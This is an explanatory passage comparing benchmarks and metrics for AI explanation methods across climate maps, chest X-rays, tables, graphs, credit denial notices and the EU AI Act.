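When features are correlated, the effect of removing one is harder to interpret. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing it may not change the output. In tabular data, replacing a 20-year-old applicant's age with the mean of 45 but leaving "one year of work" unchanged creates an unusual applicant, and the output may change because of that combination.

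Ground truth is also easier to create for some data than for others. For *M4*, a benchmark that covers images and text, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) paint patches onto photographs, reverse their labels and train networks on the result. A network that labels these photographs correctly must be using the patches. No similar method shows what an existing climate network relies on. Bommer and colleagues argue that exact ground truth would require either perfect knowledge of how the network uses its information or a specially engineered network.

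### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose researchers use a metric to score two methods, A and B, on photographs and on tables. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. All known methods score between 0.05 and 0.15 on photographs and between 0.60 and 0.90 on tables. Random attributions get the lowest scores, 0.05 on photographs and 0.60 on tables.

| Way of scoring | Method | Photographs | Tables | Average |
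|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | A | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Raw score | B | 0.08 | 0.80 | **0.44** |
| Rank | A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rank | B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Skill, if perfect is 1 | A | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Skill, if perfect is 1 | B | 0.03 | 0.50 | **0.27** |
| Skill, if perfect is the best known score | A | 0.90 | 0.33 | **0.62** |
| Skill, if perfect is the best known score | B | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

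B has the higher raw average only because scores vary more on tables than on photographs. A's lead on photographs is 60% of the range of scores on that data, which is proportionally larger than B's lead on tables, at a third of the range.

Ranks remove the difference in scale, but they don't show how wide a lead is. They also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. If a third method came between A and B on photographs and last on tables, A's average rank would stay at 1.5, but B's would worsen from 1.5 to 2.

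Bommer and colleagues borrow a solution from weather forecasting, the skill score:

skill = (score − score of a random explanation) / (perfect score − score of a random explanation).

A skill of 0 means no better than random, and a negative skill means worse. Skill preserves the size of the differences, but calculating it requires choosing what counts as a perfect score. In the example, B ranks higher if a perfect score is 1, which may be unattainable on photographs, but A ranks higher if a perfect score is the best any method has reached.

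The *M4* results for ResNet-50, an image network, show why a random reference is useful. One metric measures how far the output falls when the pixels ranked most important are removed first. Grad-CAM scored 0.628 and integrated gradients 0.709, but random attributions scored 0.599. On a scale where random attributions score 0 and a perfect score is 1, Grad-CAM's skill is only 0.07 and that of integrated gradients is 0.27. Another metric compares the output curve for this removal order with the curve for removing the least important pixels first. On that metric, random attributions scored 0.008, and Grad-CAM (0.424) scored higher than integrated gradients (0.377).

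A random reference can also be too easy to beat. Every method Bommer and colleagues tested on one of their networks had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93 for stability. Random explanations presumably change so much from one input to the next that almost any real method looks stable by comparison.

### Climate maps

Bommer and colleagues used 40 runs of a climate simulation, each with a temperature map for every year from 1920 to 2080. They trained two networks to identify the decade a map came from. The first was a multilayer perceptron, which receives the map as a list of 13,680 temperatures. The second was a convolutional network, which scans the map with a small window and so uses information about which points are neighbours. The two networks were about equally accurate.

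For both networks, integrated gradients and gradient × input were more faithful than plain gradients and SmoothGrad but responded less to changes in the network's weights. Rankings for stability, concentration and overlap with a marked region depended on the network. The region was the North Atlantic, where earlier work had found that a patch of cooling helps to identify the decade. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, overlapped with this region more than any other method for the perceptron but came second to last for the convolutional network.

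No method scored above 0.33 on overlap in this comparison. Bommer and colleagues suggest they may have chosen the region badly, since a network does not have to rely on the area climate scientists expect.

Another common test measures whether a method gives different explanations for different classes. This is reasonable for classes such as "dog" and "car". But when the classes are decades, neighbouring ones have similar temperatures, so similar explanations for them may be correct. Bommer and colleagues recommend the test only when classes are clearly separate.

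### Chest X-rays

Radiologists can mark where a disease is, which gives medical images a reference that climate maps lack. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding on X-rays as this reference. It compared seven heatmap methods with a separate group of radiologists who outlined the same findings. This comparison matters because experts disagree about outlines, so even a very good explanation would not get a perfect score.

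Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists'. Its most important pixel landed inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The results varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56% above for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

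The network detected support devices, such as tubes, very well, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is chance, but the overlap for these devices was only 0.163. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so they probably could not trace a thin tube even if the network relied on it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap method caused the poor overlap.

These difficulties could not have been predicted from a general benchmark. When Li, Du and colleagues painted patches onto photographs, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all located them almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.998. The patches were large and artificial, so they were much easier to locate than a small lesion, and the networks had to rely on them.

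### Text, tables and graphs

*M4* applies the same metrics to 5,000 photographs and to a collection of film reviews. One of the metrics, which doesn't require removing features, averages the attributions that a method gives for several networks on the same input, then measures how closely each network's attribution matches the average. This works for any kind of data, but it gives high scores to methods that ignore the network. An edge detector, for example, would get a perfect score because it would produce the same heatmap for every network.

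Pereira and colleagues tested three methods on 32 tabular datasets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble, none of which are deep networks. The methods were LIME; Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling; and feature ablation, which replaces one column at a time with its mean and records the change in the output. One faithfulness metric correlates attributions with such changes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by performance and averaged the scores within each group. For cases that all three models got right, these averages were 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME.

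Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation performs almost the same calculation as the metric. On a second faithfulness metric, which removes columns in order of importance, the three methods scored nearly the same. LIME's explanations had the smallest worst-case change when the input changed slightly, so no method was best on every measure.

Their raw complexity scores also cannot be compared across datasets. They measure an explanation's complexity by its entropy, which is 0 if one column has all the weight and highest if all columns have equal weight. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of columns, which is 1.39 for their smallest table, with 4 columns, and 7.48 for their largest, with 1,776. An explanation that spreads its weight evenly over 10 of the 1,776 columns scores 2.30, which is higher than any explanation of the small table can score, even though it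 leaves out more than 99% of the columns. Complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of columns. Dividing each score by the maximum for its table would make the comparison fairer.

Graph neural networks (GNNs) take nodes and their connections as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation is usually a part of the graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that an explanation can be highly faithful on one metric and unfaithful on another. They also question whether faithfulness is always a sensible goal for such networks. If a network's output changes slightly whenever any connection changes, only the whole graph is enough to fix the output exactly, so a perfectly faithful explanation would have to include the whole graph and would be uninformative.

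Azzolin and colleagues exempt modular networks, including self-explainable networks that select part of the graph as the explanation for their output. Self-explainable networks have a different weakness. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) reports that many can classify as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. In principle, the part of the network that selects the explanation could pick one irrelevant atom for "toxic" and another for "safe", similar to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation.

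### Where rankings hold and where they flip

The most consistent pattern is that methods do well on metrics that resemble them. Feature ablation ranked first on tables, and its counterpart, occlusion, ranked first on documents in DocXEval. On photographs, occlusion's rank depended heavily on the metric. The success of these methods in several domains is therefore weak evidence that they are more faithful.

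LIME's ranking relative to attention differs between studies. It ranked well behind raw attention in Klein and colleagues' tests on images, but ahead of attention weights on comprehensiveness in DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews. The two studies also used different networks and metrics, so the kind of data may not be the cause. Still, a developer who took the image result as general advice could pick the worse method for text.

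The climate results suggest that the domain is sometimes also too broad a category. Several rankings changed between the two networks, even though the data, task and accuracy were the same.

### Different measures within healthcare

Researchers in the same field can also disagree about what to measure. Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with a reference answer, but *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) argues that such references are unsuitable for judging whether an explanation succeeds, because success depends on the user and context as well as the model and explanation.

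The reviewers searched five databases in May 2024 and found 13,860 records, including duplicates. They kept 82 of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last stage. They dropped 84 that had no study with users, 39 whose study did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training assessing breast cancer predictions.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most evaluation studies measure understanding, trust and performance. But researchers define and measure such properties in several ways and don't agree on which matter most. The users also vary, from doctors to patients to healthy people learning about their risks. The claim that method A explains better in healthcare could therefore mean that its heatmaps overlap more with a radiologist's outline, that doctors trust it more or that patients understand it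 better. These results may disagree, since people can trust an explanation more without making better decisions.

### Credit denial notices

A law can settle some of these choices by specifying who receives an explanation and what it must contain. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted. Laub and colleagues' list of requirements for insurance pricing has a similar role, but it is only a proposal.

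Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

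Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, the 75th percentile of each feature.

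The choice of comparison applicant can change the main reason given for a decision. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.5 to an applicant's risk score, and each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.05. The applicant has 4 years of history and uses 60% of the available credit. Compared with someone just above the approval threshold, who has 5 years and uses 40%, the applicant's shorter history adds 0.5 to the score and higher credit use adds 1.0. Compared with a very strong applicant, who has 15 years and uses 20%, history adds 5.5 and credit use adds 2.0. The main reason switches from credit use to history, even though the applicant has only one year less history than someone the lender would approve.

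How to treat interactions remains an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

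A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Fixing both would lower the score by 5.5, but fixing late payments and either of the interacting factors would lower it by 7. The applicant would also have no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if it were wrong.

Ranking factors by the fall in the last column would cause a different problem. If a short history and high credit use were each enough to cause the whole penalty, improving only one would not reduce it, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notice do not determine which approach is right, and they leave open how to judge and combine the comparisons.

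The requirement remains in force, although the guidance around it has changed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on notices for credit decisions made with complex algorithms in 2025. A rule it issued in April 2026 narrowed other parts of the credit regulations but kept the duty to notify.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries, but its requirements for explanations differ by reader. Sovrano and colleagues translated three groups of provisions on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, into properties that explanations should have. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property and calculated a score between 0 and 1 for each provision, giving less weight to optional or partial requirements.

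| Provision | What it covers | Required properties | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Explanations for people affected by a decision | Faithful, stable and short | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 | Instructions for use and human oversight | Faithful, reasonably complete and stable | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | Faithful, complete, stable and detailed | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

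SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, and RuleSHAP uses them to build rules. Partial dependence plots show a feature's average effect on the output. They don't satisfy Article 86 because they describe the whole model, while an affected person needs an explanation of one decision.

The scores are useful for shortlisting methods, but the ratings behind them are relative judgements drawn from the literature. ChatGPT made the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one. Because the scores are averages, a method can also fail a mandatory requirement and still score well. Anchors, for example, has the lowest possible rating for stability but ranks second for Article 86 because its explanations are very short.

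Pereira and colleagues' experiments also conflict with some of the ratings. Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP 4 for stability and LIME 1, but in the experiments on tabular data, LIME's explanations changed much less than Kernel SHAP's. Exchanging the two ratings would lower SHAP's score for Article 86 from 0.80 to 0.67 and rank it below Anchors. That would be too harsh as a general correction, because Kernel SHAP with a small number of samples is only one version of SHAP. The conflict does show that a method's reputation is a less reliable guide than a test of the version a company intends to use. Sovrano and colleagues found that small changes to the legal weights did not change the rankings, but they did not vary the ratings in this way. They state that a high score does not prove compliance.

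Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the documentation and oversight duties on systems such as credit scoring were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so companies need to check the date in the current version of the law.

### General and domain-specific benchmarks

General benchmarks are easy to reuse and make it harder for developers to pick a favourable test. As early as 2022, *OpenXAI* offered six attribution methods and eleven metrics in one package, and researchers could add their own data and models. A broad benchmark can also show that a method fails everywhere or that a metric gives high scores to methods that ignore the model. A specialist in one field might never run the comparison that reveals these problems.

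A domain-specific benchmark can include the cases and readers that matter. A hospital could not have learned about the problem with small lung lesions from an average over many photographs. Such benchmarks take a lot of expert work to build, and Saporta and colleagues needed five radiologists for theirs, but others can reuse them. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, uses the same outlines and comparison with radiologists.

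It seems sensible to use general benchmarks to rule out methods and domain-specific tests to choose among the rest. Bommer and colleagues recommend that users decide which properties their task requires, score several methods on their own network, and then pick one. For their perceptron, they chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, but they suggest adding a gradient-based method because it responds better to changes in the weights. Their procedure needs no new annotations unless the user wants to measure overlap, so even a small team could do this before relying on a ranking from another field.
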